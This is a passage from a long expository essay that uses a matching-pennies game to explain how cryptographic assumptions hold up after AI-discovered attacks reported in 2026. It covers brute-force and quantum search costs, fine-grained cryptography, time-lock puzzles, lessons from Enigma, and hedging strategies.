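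Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that each had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They wrote that the weaknesses are flaws in the underlying mathematics rather than programming errors, do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and are unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers. Neither company will publish its methods. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, reported on 6 December that both plan to switch their own systems by mid-2027.

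In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) infers that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Elliptic-curve systems, which protect much of today's internet traffic, rely on a version of the discrete logarithm problem that uses points on a curve instead of powers of a number. The NSA told organisations to look for several kinds of algorithm in their systems, including every elliptic curve except two larger ones, P-384 and P-521. It did not list RSA, and it accepted RSA or P-384 as a temporary measure where newer signatures are not yet available. Valsorda also infers that the attack runs on ordinary computers, since the NSA mentioned no breakthrough in building quantum ones.

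Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure. The NSA's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and RSA with keys of at least 3,072 bits, so the agency would probably have made the same choices without a new attack. Hurst suggests that the urgency may simply reflect how quickly AI is improving at mathematics and how slowly governments replace equipment. The companies have since confirmed that there are real weaknesses, but not which systems have them.

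Steven Bellovin (2026), in *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms*, also infers from the list that AI has probably made no progress on factoring, because RSA is still on it. The September records are consistent with this, since they used known methods. But Hurst's objection applies here too. If the NSA copied its list from older guidance, RSA's place on it reveals little about recent discoveries.

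The NSA's concession that some old systems might still need 2,048-bit RSA fits Valsorda's reading better. With published attacks, it would take less work to break 2,048-bit RSA than a 256-bit curve, so it would be odd to tolerate RSA while warning about the curve, unless the curve had lost strength. This is only modest evidence, because a need to keep old equipment working could also explain the exception.

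An attack could plausibly threaten only the smaller curves. The best published general attack takes about 2¹²⁸ operations on a 256-bit curve and 2¹⁹² on a 384-bit one. If a new algorithm halved these exponents, much as Claude's attack did for HAWK, it would take about 2⁶⁴ and 2⁹⁶ operations. A rich organisation could carry out the first attack but not the second. Nobody outside the companies and the government has published evidence that such an algorithm exists.

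If Valsorda is right, the attack would damage some of this field's protocols more than others. Gopalakrishna's system uses Pedersen commitments, which people often build on 256-bit curves. The attack would let a sender open a commitment to any number, but it would not help a receiver read the hidden number. The damage to Schnorr's proof would be worse, because the attacker could calculate Alice's secret from public information. If Ann and Ben had exchanged a seed using only a 256-bit curve, Cal could work it out.

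### Ciphers and hash functions at full strength

The published results, and Valsorda's reading of the unpublished ones, affect quite different parts of cryptography:

| Result | Kind of failure | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK | Concrete, at every key size | Signatures |
| Seven-round AES | Concrete, for a weakened cipher | No pseudorandom function in normal use |
| Factoring of 862-bit and 896-bit RSA numbers | Concrete, through engineering | Short RSA keys and binding in Blum's coin flip |
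| Refutation of ETH | Asymptotic | Arguments that assume exponential hardness |
| Module lattices | Asymptotic, quantum only | Post-quantum key exchange and signatures, in theory |
| Ring-LWR commitment | Design | Binding in that scheme |
| Undisclosed weaknesses | Concrete, if Valsorda is right | Key exchange, signatures and binding on 256-bit curves |

Nobody has published an AI attack that meaningfully weakens either full AES or any hash function that experts still recommend. Human researchers had already broken SHA-1. Some symmetric schemes in *CryptanalysisBench* failed at full strength, including SpoC, whose key a model could recover. But these designs were less studied, and in at least one case the flaw was in how the scheme used its scrambling step, not in the step itself.

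Green offers a reason to expect this difference to last. Public-key encryption needs a problem that is easy for one person to reverse and hard for everyone else, and people have found only a handful of mathematical structures with this property. Structure can also help an attacker. The designer of a symmetric cipher can make it as messy as possible, since nobody needs a shortcut through it. The lattice results fit this explanation, because Anthropic's quantum attack exploits the structure that makes module lattices efficient.

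No proof reduces the security of a cipher like AES to an older, better-studied problem, though, so people trust it mainly because attacks have failed. The July result adds only a little to that evidence, because it reflects one week of work by a model that other systems have since surpassed.

The companies' statement gives some indirect reassurance about AES and SHA-3. Moving to post-quantum cryptography replaces public-key methods and would not repair a broken symmetric cipher, so the advice would make little sense if AES were the problem. ML-KEM and ML-DSA use hash functions from the SHA-3 family internally, so a serious weakness in those functions would probably affect the standards, and the companies wrote that their findings do not. An Odd who generates moves with full AES and commits to them with Naor's scheme therefore has no known reason to change either. If Ann and Ben exchanged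 their seed over a 256-bit curve, they have a reason to change now, because Cal may have kept a recording of the exchange.

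## How large a computing gap the guarantees tolerate

If Even's only advantage over Odd is more and faster hardware, theorems about polynomial time are a poor guide to the safety of a 128-bit seed. They ignore constant factors, so a machine a trillion times faster than Odd's counts as its equal. Their definition of "efficient" can also mislead when the seed length n is fixed at 128. An attack that takes n²⁰ steps is efficient because it runs in polynomial time, but it needs 2¹⁴⁰ steps, more than trying every seed. One that takes 2^(n/4) steps is classed as inefficient, yet it needs only 2³² steps, which a laptop can run in a few seconds.

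Concrete security replaces these growth rates with two numbers. A generator is (t, e)-secure if no algorithm that runs for at most t operations can tell its output from coin flips with an advantage above e. Cryptographers usually say a scheme has 128 bits of security if t/e is at least 2¹²⁸ for every known attack. The e to use in the 2ne limit on Even's winnings is then Even's budget t divided by 2¹²⁸.

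### What a training budget could search

Training a leading AI model is a useful measure of a very large computation. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ (about 2⁸⁶) operations to train. backslashN (2026) writes in *backslashN's Shortform* that this total includes the later stages of training, though a commenter there notes that the largest models may have used more.

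A 128-bit seed has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. If Even could test one per operation, trying them all would take over three trillion such budgets, and testing a real cipher key takes far more than one operation. With one such budget, Even would have about one chance in 3.4 trillion of finding the seed, so its expected gain over a million rounds of matching pennies would be less than a millionth of a coin. Trying every 256-bit seed would take about 10⁵¹ budgets.

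Each extra key bit doubles Even's search. Moving from a 128-bit to a 256-bit AES key raises the number of rounds from 10 to 14, which adds about 40 percent to Odd's work per move and multiplies Even's work by 3.4 × 10³⁸. If Even's budget started at 10²⁶ operations and doubled every year, it would reach 2¹²⁸ operations after about 42 years.

Even can do better by attacking many players at once. Suppose about four billion (2³²) agents each have their own 128-bit seed and apply the same pseudorandom function to 1, 2, 3 and so on. Even records every agent's first 200 moves in a table. For each guessed seed, it computes the first 200 moves once and looks them up in the table, which tests the guess against every agent. Even should find one agent's seed after about 2⁹⁶ guesses, but it can't choose which agent's.

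| Even's task | Guesses | Budgets of 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| Search every 64-bit seed | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | about one five-millionth |
| Search every 80-bit seed | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | about 1/80 |
| Find any one of 2³² 128-bit seeds | 7.9 × 10²⁸ | about 800 |
| Search every 128-bit seed | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 3.4 trillion |
| Search every 256-bit seed | 1.2 × 10⁷⁷ | 1.2 × 10⁵¹ |

A large company or government might one day have eight hundred budgets' worth of computing power. The agents can prevent the attack by each adding their own name to the function's input, so that each guess tests only one agent.

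The same trick can also work against a player who switches seeds during a game. Even could compute the opening moves for a huge number of seeds beforehand, then compare Odd's moves after each switch with the list. If Odd restarts from round 1 with every seed, each switch gives Even another chance to find a match, so switching no longer reduces Even's expected gain. If Odd instead continues the round count across seeds, a list made for round 1 is useless when the next seed starts at round 1,025.

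### Quantum search

Using an algorithm Lov Grover published in 1996, a quantum computer could find an n-bit key in about 2^(n/2) steps, in effect halving the key's length. The computer assigns every possible key a number called an *amplitude*, whose square is the probability of reading out that key. Each step reverses the sign of the right key's amplitude and then reflects every amplitude about the average.

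With four keys, each amplitude starts at 1/2. Reversing the sign of the right key's amplitude makes it −1/2 and lowers the average to 1/4. Reflecting every amplitude about that average changes the right key's to 1 and the others to 0, so the computer reads out the right key with certainty after a single step. With more keys, each step adds only a little to the right key's amplitude, and the number of steps needed grows with the square root of the number of keys.

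For a 128-bit seed, that is about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ steps. Each step includes a complete run of the cipher, and the steps must run in sequence. At a very generous billion steps per second, a quantum computer would need about 460 years. Adding machines helps less than it would in an ordinary search. A million machines that each search a millionth of the keys would still need nearly six months, a thousandth of the original time. With a 256-bit seed, a single machine would need about 2.7 × 10³⁸ steps. Bennett and colleagues proved in 1997 that no quantum algorithm that can only test keys can do substantially better, so Odd can cancel Grover's speed-up by doubling the length of the seed.

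### Energy

Physics also limits searches by ordinary computers. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at temperature T takes at least

kT ln 2

of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. If each guess erased just one bit, searching every 128-bit seed would take about 10¹⁸ joules, or roughly 1 percent of the electricity the world uses in a year. So this bound does not put a 128-bit seed out of reach. Actual hardware is a much tighter constraint. At 10¹² operations per joule, roughly what current AI chips achieve, the search would use over three million years of the world's electricity.

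For a 256-bit seed, the theoretical minimum is about 3 × 10⁵⁶ joules, more energy than two trillion stars like the Sun would give off in their lifetimes. But a computer that never erased information could in principle use less than this, and the steps of Grover's algorithm are reversible, so they don't require erasing information. The bound also assumes that Even has to test every seed, so it does not apply if Even has a better algorithm.

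### When the lead is only quadratic

Ann and Ben, who want to agree on a seed while Cal listens, might have to manage with a much smaller margin. If every algebraic method of key exchange failed, they could fall back on an idea that Ralph Merkle proposed as a student in 1974. Barak and Mahmoody (2008), in *Merkle's Key Agreement Protocol is Optimal*, describe a version that needs only a public function H with random-looking outputs:

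1. Ann picks 10n random numbers between 1 and n², and publishes H of each.
2. Ben does the same with his own 10n numbers.
3. They look for an output that both of them published. The number that produced it becomes their secret.

Ann and Ben almost certainly have a number in common, for the same reason that two people in a small crowd often share a birthday. When their outputs match, each knows which of their own numbers gave that output. Cal also sees the match but has to search for the number, which takes n²/2 tries on average.

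If n is a billion, Ann computes H ten billion times, and Cal needs about 5 × 10¹⁷ tries, or 50 million times as much work. But if Cal's machine is a million times faster than Ann's and her computation takes ten seconds, he finds the secret in about eight minutes. To make Cal spend 10²⁶ operations, Ann and Ben would each have to compute H about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ times and, at 16 bytes per output, publish over two petabytes. *On the Communication Complexity of Key-Agreement Protocols* (2021) concludes that Merkle's method is probably impractical because it requires sending so much data.

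Merkle argued that such a lead becomes more useful as computers improve. If everyone's machine becomes 1,000 times faster, Ann and Ben can make n 1,000 times larger in the same ten seconds, and Cal needs 1,000 times as long as before. But this protects only new exchanges, because Cal can use his faster machine on a recording of an old one.

Ann and Ben cannot improve much on Merkle's protocol with a cleverer one of the same kind. The attack by Impagliazzo and Rudich took around n⁶ tries, which left open the possibility of a protocol taking 10⁹ operations to run and 10⁵⁴ to break. Barak and Mahmoody ruled this out by showing that an eavesdropper can learn the secret with a number of tries proportional to n² if Ann and Ben each consult a random function at most n times and have no other source of hardness. If Cal has a quantum computer, Grover's algorithm reduces the attack on Merkle's protocol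 to about n tries, so Ann and Ben lose their advantage. Brassard and colleagues later designed a protocol that Ann and Ben can run on ordinary computers and that should take a quantum eavesdropper nearly n^1.5 tries to break.

### Fine-grained assumptions

*Fine-grained cryptography* deliberately accepts such margins. *Hardness Self-Amplification in Linear Algebra and Fine-Grained Cryptography* (Couteau, Melissaris and Sajith, 2026) explains that the field requires security only against opponents who run for at most Nᶜ steps, where N is the honest players' running time and c is a constant above 1. In return, it may be able to rely on weaker assumptions, several of which failed in autumn 2026.

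One popular and long-held assumption was that the 3SUM problem, deciding whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero, takes about n² steps. Claude discovered a faster algorithm, which *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) simplified and extended. The algorithm takes about n^1.9992 steps. *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication), k-SUM Hypothesis Refuted for Odd k* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) then gave algorithms that beat the conjectured limit for sums of any fixed odd number of terms.

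The savings are tiny so far. For a billion numbers, n² is less than 2 percent larger than n^1.9992, and the new algorithm's overheads would outweigh that difference. But *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) notes that follow-up work has already produced faster algorithms.

The same discovery refuted the conjecture about *Zero-k-Clique*, the problem of finding k points in a network that are all linked to each other, with link weights that add up to zero. *The Planted Orthogonal Vectors Problem* (2025) describes a key exchange by LaVigne, Lincoln and Vassilevska Williams that relies on this problem being hard for random networks. An algorithm that is faster on every network is also faster on random ones, so any version of the assumption that rules out this speedup is now false. A slightly weaker version could still be true and give Ann and Ben a slightly smaller lead.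 That lead was never more than quadratic, because the protocol works much like Merkle's.

The new algorithm does not speed up Orthogonal Vectors, the problem of finding two lists of zeros and ones that never have a 1 in the same place. *The Planted Orthogonal Vectors Problem* suggests a generalisation of this problem as a possible basis for a computing gap larger than quadratic, but nobody has built a scheme that achieves this.

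Merkle's approach also survives the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Biham, Goren and Ishai showed that Ann and Ben can replace the random function with a one-way function that takes nearly exponential time to invert. As with Odd's seed, the new satisfiability algorithms would need a variable for each of the s gates in the function's circuit. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time as

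2^O(s log log s / √log s)

which beats trying all n-bit inputs only if s grows barely faster than n. They also point out that an older and weaker hypothesis from 1990 still stands. It holds that no algorithm for satisfiability reduces the exponent from n to a smaller power, such as n^0.99.

Couteau and colleagues use a more familiar problem, solving linear equations. Odd keeps a list x secret and publishes a large n-by-n table of numbers M and the product Mx. Computing Mx takes about n² operations, while recovering x means solving n equations in n unknowns. They prove that this function is one-way in the fine-grained sense even if only a minute fraction of tables have any equations that are slightly hard to solve. If it were not one-way, some solver would work on a small share of random tables. Given a hard table, that solver could make small random changes that leave x the same until it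 reached a table it could solve, and so it could solve almost all tables.

AI has already narrowed this margin too. Solving the equations takes about as long as multiplying two matrices, and Couteau and colleagues report that an OpenAI result, since extended, lowered the best exponent for matrix multiplication from just under 2.372 to 2.25. For 100,000 unknowns, ignoring overheads, this cuts Odd's lead over the best attack from a factor of about 72 to about 18. Odd's lead over practical methods is much larger, because schoolbook elimination takes about n³ steps for n unknowns. Even that lead is too small against an opponent with a million times Odd's computing power.

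If one-way functions don't exist, Odd can't rely on some of the main problems in fine-grained cryptography either. *The Planted Orthogonal Vectors Problem* reports a proof by Alman, Huang and Yeo that, without one-way functions, the assumptions that random instances of k-SUM and Zero-k-Clique are hard also fail once k is large enough.

### Locks that measure time

A *time-lock puzzle* hides a value for a while and then lets anyone recover it. In the design that Rivest, Shamir and Wagner proposed in 1996, the solver squares a number t times in a row, each time keeping only the remainder after division by N, a product of two secret primes. Each squaring needs the previous result, so a million processors are no faster than one. The puzzle's maker knows the primes and can take a shortcut. If N is 21, for example, squaring 2 five times gives 2³², but the maker knows that the remainders repeat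 every (3 − 1)(7 − 1) = 12 powers. Since 32 − 24 = 8, the maker can compute 2⁸ = 256 instead and get the same remainder, 4.

Such a puzzle could stop Odd from refusing to open a losing commitment, because Even could recover the choice after the game without Odd's help. It would also remove much of a data centre's advantage, which comes from running many processors at once. But a faster processor still shortens the delay. In 1999 Rivest published a puzzle of about 80 trillion squarings that he expected to take 35 years. Bernard Fabrot solved it in 2019 after about three and a half years on an ordinary computer, and a team with specialised hardware needed about two months.

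If Even has a similar 20-fold advantage in speed, a ten-minute lock lasts 30 seconds. Odd can make the lock 20 times longer with little extra computation, but a receiver with ordinary hardware would then have to wait over three hours. Odd also needs N to be hard to factor, since anyone who finds its prime factors can take the same shortcut. Using only a hash function would avoid that dependence, but Barak and Mahmoody cite a proof that time-lock puzzles of this kind cannot be built from a random function alone.

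### When computation has a price

Even may have enough computing power to run a search and still decide that it isn't worthwhile. *Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) analyses games in which a player's payoff depends on both the outcome and the computation used to reach it. In one example, a player sees a large number and can win $2 by correctly saying whether it is prime, lose $1,000 by being wrong, or take $1 for not answering. Under ordinary game theory, the player should work out the answer however long the number is. But if the computation costs more than the extra dollar, the player should take the $1.

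Halpern and Pass similarly argue that a player's moves only have to look random to an opponent that spends as much as it is willing to on predicting them. Suppose 10²⁶ operations cost Even $10 million, and knowing Odd's seed is worth $1 billion to Even. Even should then search for a 90-bit seed, which would cost about $60 million on average to find, but not for a 95-bit seed, which would cost about $2 billion. If the price of computing fell by a factor of ten, Odd could make up for it by adding four bits to the seed.

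Deducting the cost of computation from players' payoffs can also leave a game with no equilibrium. Halpern and Pass consider rock, paper, scissors when choosing at random reduces a player's payoff slightly more than picking a fixed move. A player can always pick the move that beats the opponent's most likely choice, do at least as well on average as by randomizing, and avoid the extra deduction. So neither player randomizes in equilibrium. Two fixed moves are not an equilibrium either, since at least one player would want to switch. Halpern and Pass show that equilibria exist under fairly natural conditions if randomizing doesn't reduce payoffs.

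Fortnow and Santhanam (2009), in *Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time*, treat computing time as a delay that reduces the value of winning. A player who takes t steps has their payoff multiplied by

(1 − δ)ᵗ

where δ is smaller for a more patient player or a faster computer. If two players both lose half their payoff for every second they take, and one computer runs a million times faster, its owner's δ is about a million times smaller.

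They apply this to a game in which Alice sends Bob a number and Bob tries to factor it. The winner gets 2 and the loser gets 1, before discounting. Without discounting, Bob always wins, because he can take as long as he likes. Suppose instead that payoffs halve every second, Alice's computer runs a million steps per second, and Bob's runs a trillion. If Bob takes a second to factor the number, his prize of 2 is worth only 1, which he could have had by giving up at once. Alice can write down a random 50,000-bit number in about a twentieth of a second and lose only about 3 percent of her payoff. Nobody knows how to factor most such numbers in the trillion steps Bob's computer can run in a second, so he should give up.

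Fortnow and Santhanam prove a general version in which Alice's discount rate is ε and Bob's is εᶜ, so a larger c gives Bob a greater computing advantage. If the fastest way to factor an n-digit number took n³ steps, Bob would win in every equilibrium with c = 4, but with c = 2 there would be an equilibrium in which Alice wins, and she could choose it because she moves first. If no polynomial-time algorithm can factor a noticeable share of Alice's numbers, she can win however large c is. The same reasoning works for any one-way function. Bob could still beat her with a table of every number she might send and its factors, but the table would be exponentially large.

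Fortnow and Santhanam contrast this with a game in which each player names a whole number and the larger number wins. If the players are evenly matched, they can spend so long writing out huge numbers that the prize becomes worthless to both. If one has a large enough advantage in computing power, that player wins in some equilibria. Speed helps in this game because a player can beat any number with a little more work. In the factoring game, extra speed helps Bob only if it lets him factor the number before the prize loses its value.

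## Whether the weaker side can tell that it is still hidden

If Even finds a way to predict Odd's generator, it has good reason not to tell anyone. Once the break is public, Odd can switch to flipping a coin, which makes the discovery useless. If Even keeps quiet, Odd keeps using the generator and bases other decisions on the false belief that its moves are secret.

The evader from earlier averages 0.75 a day by mixing two roads correctly. Suppose it can also stay at home and earn 0.5. If the pursuer has secretly learned to predict its choices, the evader sets out each morning expecting 0.75 and gets 0. It would stay at home if it knew, so it loses 0.5 a day by not knowing. An evader that wrongly suspects exposure and stays at home loses 0.25 a day. Setting out is better as long as the evader thinks the chance of exposure is below one in three.

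A secret break can also make conflict between governments more likely. A state that believes its plans are hidden may try a bluff or a surprise attack that its rival already knows about. The rival could often prevent this by revealing what it knows, but then it would lose its source.

### Enigma

In the Second World War, the German armed forces protected much of their radio traffic with Enigma, a cipher machine. Polish mathematicians first broke it in 1932 and shared their methods with Britain and France in 1939. Codebreakers at Bletchley Park then read Enigma messages on a large scale, and Germany kept using the machine until the end of the war.

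The Allies had to limit how they used decrypted messages. In the Mediterranean, British commanders generally sent a reconnaissance aircraft to find a convoy before attacking it, so that the convoy's crews would have an innocent explanation to report. In June 1941 the Royal Navy used decrypted messages to hunt the supply ships of the battleship Bismarck. The Admiralty decided to leave two alone to avoid suspicion, but British warships came across both by chance. A German naval inquiry into the losses concluded that the cipher was still secure. Later inquiries also looked for other causes, such as spies and radio direction finding.

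Even unconfirmed German suspicion could have hurt the Allies badly. When the U-boat fleet added a fourth wheel to its machines in February 1942, Bletchley Park lost most of its access to the fleet's messages for about ten months.

Britain also didn't know at first that Germany was reading one of its convoy ciphers. It found firm evidence in decrypted Enigma messages in 1943 and replaced the cipher. A weaker reasoner usually can't read its opponent's messages, so it has to watch the opponent's behaviour for signs that its own cipher has been broken.

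### How much a predictor can win while looking lucky

In matching pennies, Odd knows how often a fair opponent should win. Over n fair rounds, Even wins n/2 on average, with a standard deviation of

√n / 2

Over 10,000 rounds, a fair player wins 5,000 on average, with a standard deviation of 50. Suppose Even knows Odd's seed but wants to finish no more than two standard deviations above average, as a fair player does about 98 percent of the time. Even can then take only 100 extra wins. Each replaces a loss, so Even gains 200 coins instead of the 10,000 it could have won by using the seed in every round.

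| Rounds | Standard deviation of wins | Extra wins | Coins gained | Gain per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 0.20 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.002 |

The undetected gain grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so a game 100 times longer allows only ten times the gain. Dividing a long game into short ones does not help Even avoid this limit. Four matches of 10,000 rounds with 100 extra wins in each add up to 400 extra wins in 40,000 rounds, which is four standard deviations above average. A fair player reaches that total about once in 30,000 attempts.

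If Even spreads its extra wins at random over the match, Odd can't improve on this limit by looking for subtler patterns, because the number of wins is the only evidence. Even could instead play fairly until near the end and then win every round, but an alert Odd would stop it quickly, since a fair opponent wins 20 given rounds in a row only about once in a million attempts.

The limit assumes that every round has the same stakes. Suppose one round is worth 5,000 coins and the rest are worth one each. Even can play fairly in the others and use the seed only in the large round, which raises its average winnings by 5,000 coins. A fair opponent would win that round half the time, so Odd learns very little from losing it. If Odd thought there was a 1 percent chance that Even had the seed, the loss should raise this to only about 2 percent.

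A decisive move reveals more if the opponent had many ways to be wrong. If Even had to pick the right hiding place from 100 equally likely ones, a single success should raise Odd's suspicion from 1 percent to about 50 percent. The British needed the reconnaissance aircraft because finding one convoy in a large sea by luck is unlikely, so a successful attack needed another explanation.

Commanders in a war lack a benchmark for their losses because they don't know how many ships the enemy would find by chance. Odd can create a benchmark by secretly using physical coins in a random half of the rounds and the generator in the rest. If Even does much better in the generator rounds, the generator is probably the leak. Similarly, a navy could announce a false rendezvous in only one cipher and watch whether the enemy turns up. Neither test is conclusive, because a patient opponent may choose not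 to react.

### Who knew what in late 2026

The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in December 2026 left most users of cryptography in Odd's position. The companies' joint statement, which Anthropic published, describes close consultation with the US government on what to disclose and when, but does not mention a formal agreement. The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries, so outsiders can't tell how long the affected systems have been vulnerable to someone who knew how to attack them.

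Other people knew part of the story. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Cloudflare's chief executive as saying that his company had been briefed but could not yet share all the details. British officials also confirmed an undisclosed discovery. NIST (2026) urged organisations to move faster to post-quantum cryptography without naming an affected algorithm. According to Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the people who know the details are sworn to secrecy and risk losing access to further information if they speak out.

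Some companies have also stopped looking for ways to break cryptography. The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff to stop using its AI on mathematical problems whose solutions might break cryptography. int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) quotes more of the report, in which Chen warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet". The warning covered factoring, discrete logarithms, lattice problems and Boolean satisfiability, the general problem behind 3-SAT.

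Sources disagree about which companies joined this pause. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) says that the government asked the leading companies to pause but that it is unclear whether all of them did. Reuters, as summarised in Chinese in *消息称美国国家安全局拟对 AI 密码学研究实施大范围限制* (杨, 2026), cites sources who said that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all paused at the NSA's request, Anthropic in October and Google in November. The same report describes proposed rules that would require researchers to hold security clearances for sensitive work and have the NSA review major AI discoveries first. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be compulsory.

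Anthropic and OpenAI are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop attacks on widely used cryptography. The safeguards make attacks harder for criminals, but they may also stop the weaker side from using the best available models to test its own defences.

### What public silence shows

The lack of a published attack is good evidence for a hardness assumption only if capable people are looking for attacks and would report one. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that Odd's generator has a flaw, and that the leading laboratories would certainly find the flaw if they looked. If they are looking and publish 90 percent of such findings, the lack of a published attack lowers the chance of a flaw to about 1.1 percent. If they publish only 10 percent, the chance falls only to about 9.1 percent. If they have stopped looking, it stays at 10 percent.

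Secrecy and the reported pause therefore make the recent lack of published attacks much less reassuring than a similar lack in earlier decades, when academic cryptographers had strong reasons to publish. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argues that confidence in a scheme must come from its having survived rigorous scrutiny, not from an absence of attacks. Goldwasser, who co-founded a company that sells encryption products, supports caution about disclosure but opposes slowing the research.

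People who know about a break may also reveal that they know by protecting themselves. According to int08h, Google's Chrome browser will in March 2027 stop trusting certificate authorities' keys on P-256, a widely used 256-bit elliptic curve. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, uses similar clues to speculate that the NSA has long known of a weakness in such curves. In 2015 the agency dropped P-256 from its approved list, kept the larger P-384 and brought back RSA. Wang asks how the agency could be confident that a new attack would not soon reach P-384.

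This is weak evidence, because the NSA attributed its 2015 change of plan to progress in quantum computing, and an agency can choose a larger safety margin without knowing of an attack. Soghoian notes that only people with access to classified information can say whether the NSA knew.

Rumours are also an unreliable warning. Zvi (2026) writes in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* that the talk of undisclosed discoveries proved partly right, but that much of the early talk seems to have come from people misreading a prediction by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Acting on every rumour could do harm. Soghoian warns that replacing encryption in a rush could take down important systems.

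### Hedges and what each assumes

Since Odd may never learn of a break, the most useful defences are those that work without a warning.

**Combining schemes.** A *combiner* joins several schemes so that the result is secure if enough of them are. The XOR of several generators, described earlier, needs only one of them to be secure. If a test could distinguish the combined output from random bits, anyone could break the secure generator by XORing a string that might be its output with fresh output from the others, then applying the test. The seeds must be independent, since a generator XORed with itself on the same seed outputs only zeros.

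Commitments are harder to combine, because they have to be both hiding and binding. Odd could split its choice into two random bits whose XOR is the choice, and commit to each bit with a different scheme. Even must then read both commitments to learn the choice, but Odd can change it by cheating in either scheme. If Odd instead commits to the whole choice under both schemes, it must cheat in both to change the choice, but Even needs to read only one to learn it. This second method works well if both schemes are statistically hiding, because Even can then read neither.

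Ann and Ben can run two key exchanges and derive their seed from both results. Valsorda notes that the NSA, which used to recommend against such hybrids, now accepts one that combines ML-KEM with a 256-bit elliptic curve. If Valsorda is right about those curves, that hybrid may be little stronger than ML-KEM alone.

Combining also helps less if schemes are likely to fail together. If two schemes each have a 5 percent chance of failing and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.25 percent. But if there is a 1 percent chance that no one-way functions exist, no combination of computational schemes can reduce the risk below 1 percent.

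In theory, Odd can avoid choosing candidates by using Levin's universal function, described earlier, which is one-way if any one-way function exists. But it reads only about the first log₂ n bits of an n-bit input as a program, so a sound program of k bits needs an input of at least 2ᵏ bits. Even a program of 100 bits, about as long as a dozen typed characters, would need an input of about 10³⁰ bits, far more than all the world's computers can store. The practical alternative is to combine a few well-studied ciphers, but this requires at least one of those particular ciphers to be sound.

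*NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) describes the ability to change algorithms as a better measure of readiness than confidence in any one algorithm. But replacing a scheme quickly helps most after someone has announced a break. Without an announcement, Odd can only switch on a schedule and may move from a sound scheme to a broken one. Combining the two schemes avoids that risk but requires running both. Even with full knowledge of the problem, Anthropic and OpenAI expect to need until the first half of 2027 to move their own systems.

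Longer keys help when attacks become much slower as keys grow. In that case, doubling the key length is enough to offset an attack that halves the exponent, as with HAWK. The Cryptography Incident Review Group recommends the highest security level that each application can support. Longer keys give little protection against a fast polynomial-time attack or a mistake in the design.

Odd can avoid hardness assumptions by flipping a physical coin for each move instead of stretching a seed with a pseudorandom generator. Odd must then trust the device, because a biased coin gives Even an advantage and an opponent who can see the device wins every round. XORing the device's bits with a generator's output protects Odd if either source is sound. If Odd has to commit before Even moves, it can use truly random bits and a statistically hiding commitment, which no secret algorithm lets Even read.

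### Old messages and old moves

Replacing an encryption scheme does not protect messages that an opponent has already recorded. Tsai quotes an NSA warning that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to decrypt when they can. Valsorda adds that recordings of connections protected by 256-bit curves may become readable much sooner than expected. Messages can still be worth decrypting long after they were sent. American codebreakers worked until 1980 on Soviet messages from the 1940s, some of which they could read because the Soviet Union had reused pages of its one-time pads.

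How long a secret must last therefore affects when its owner needs to act. Suppose a government's plans must stay secret for ten years and replacing its encryption takes one year. If it starts now, the last message sent under the old scheme is safe only if no opponent can break that scheme in the next eleven years. A message encrypted under a combined scheme would be protected if at least one part of the scheme remained unbroken for that long.

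Odd's coin flips need protection for a much shorter time. Once Odd has shown a coin, Even cannot change the bet by later working out how Odd chose it. Recovering an old seed is also useless if Odd has stopped using it and chose the next one independently. But if Odd still uses the seed, the recorded moves can help Even find it and predict every later move.

Messages about the game are more sensitive than the moves. Suppose Odd's advisers used encrypted mail to discuss which risks Odd would never take. If Even decrypted that mail years later, it could help Even predict decisions that Odd has not yet made.
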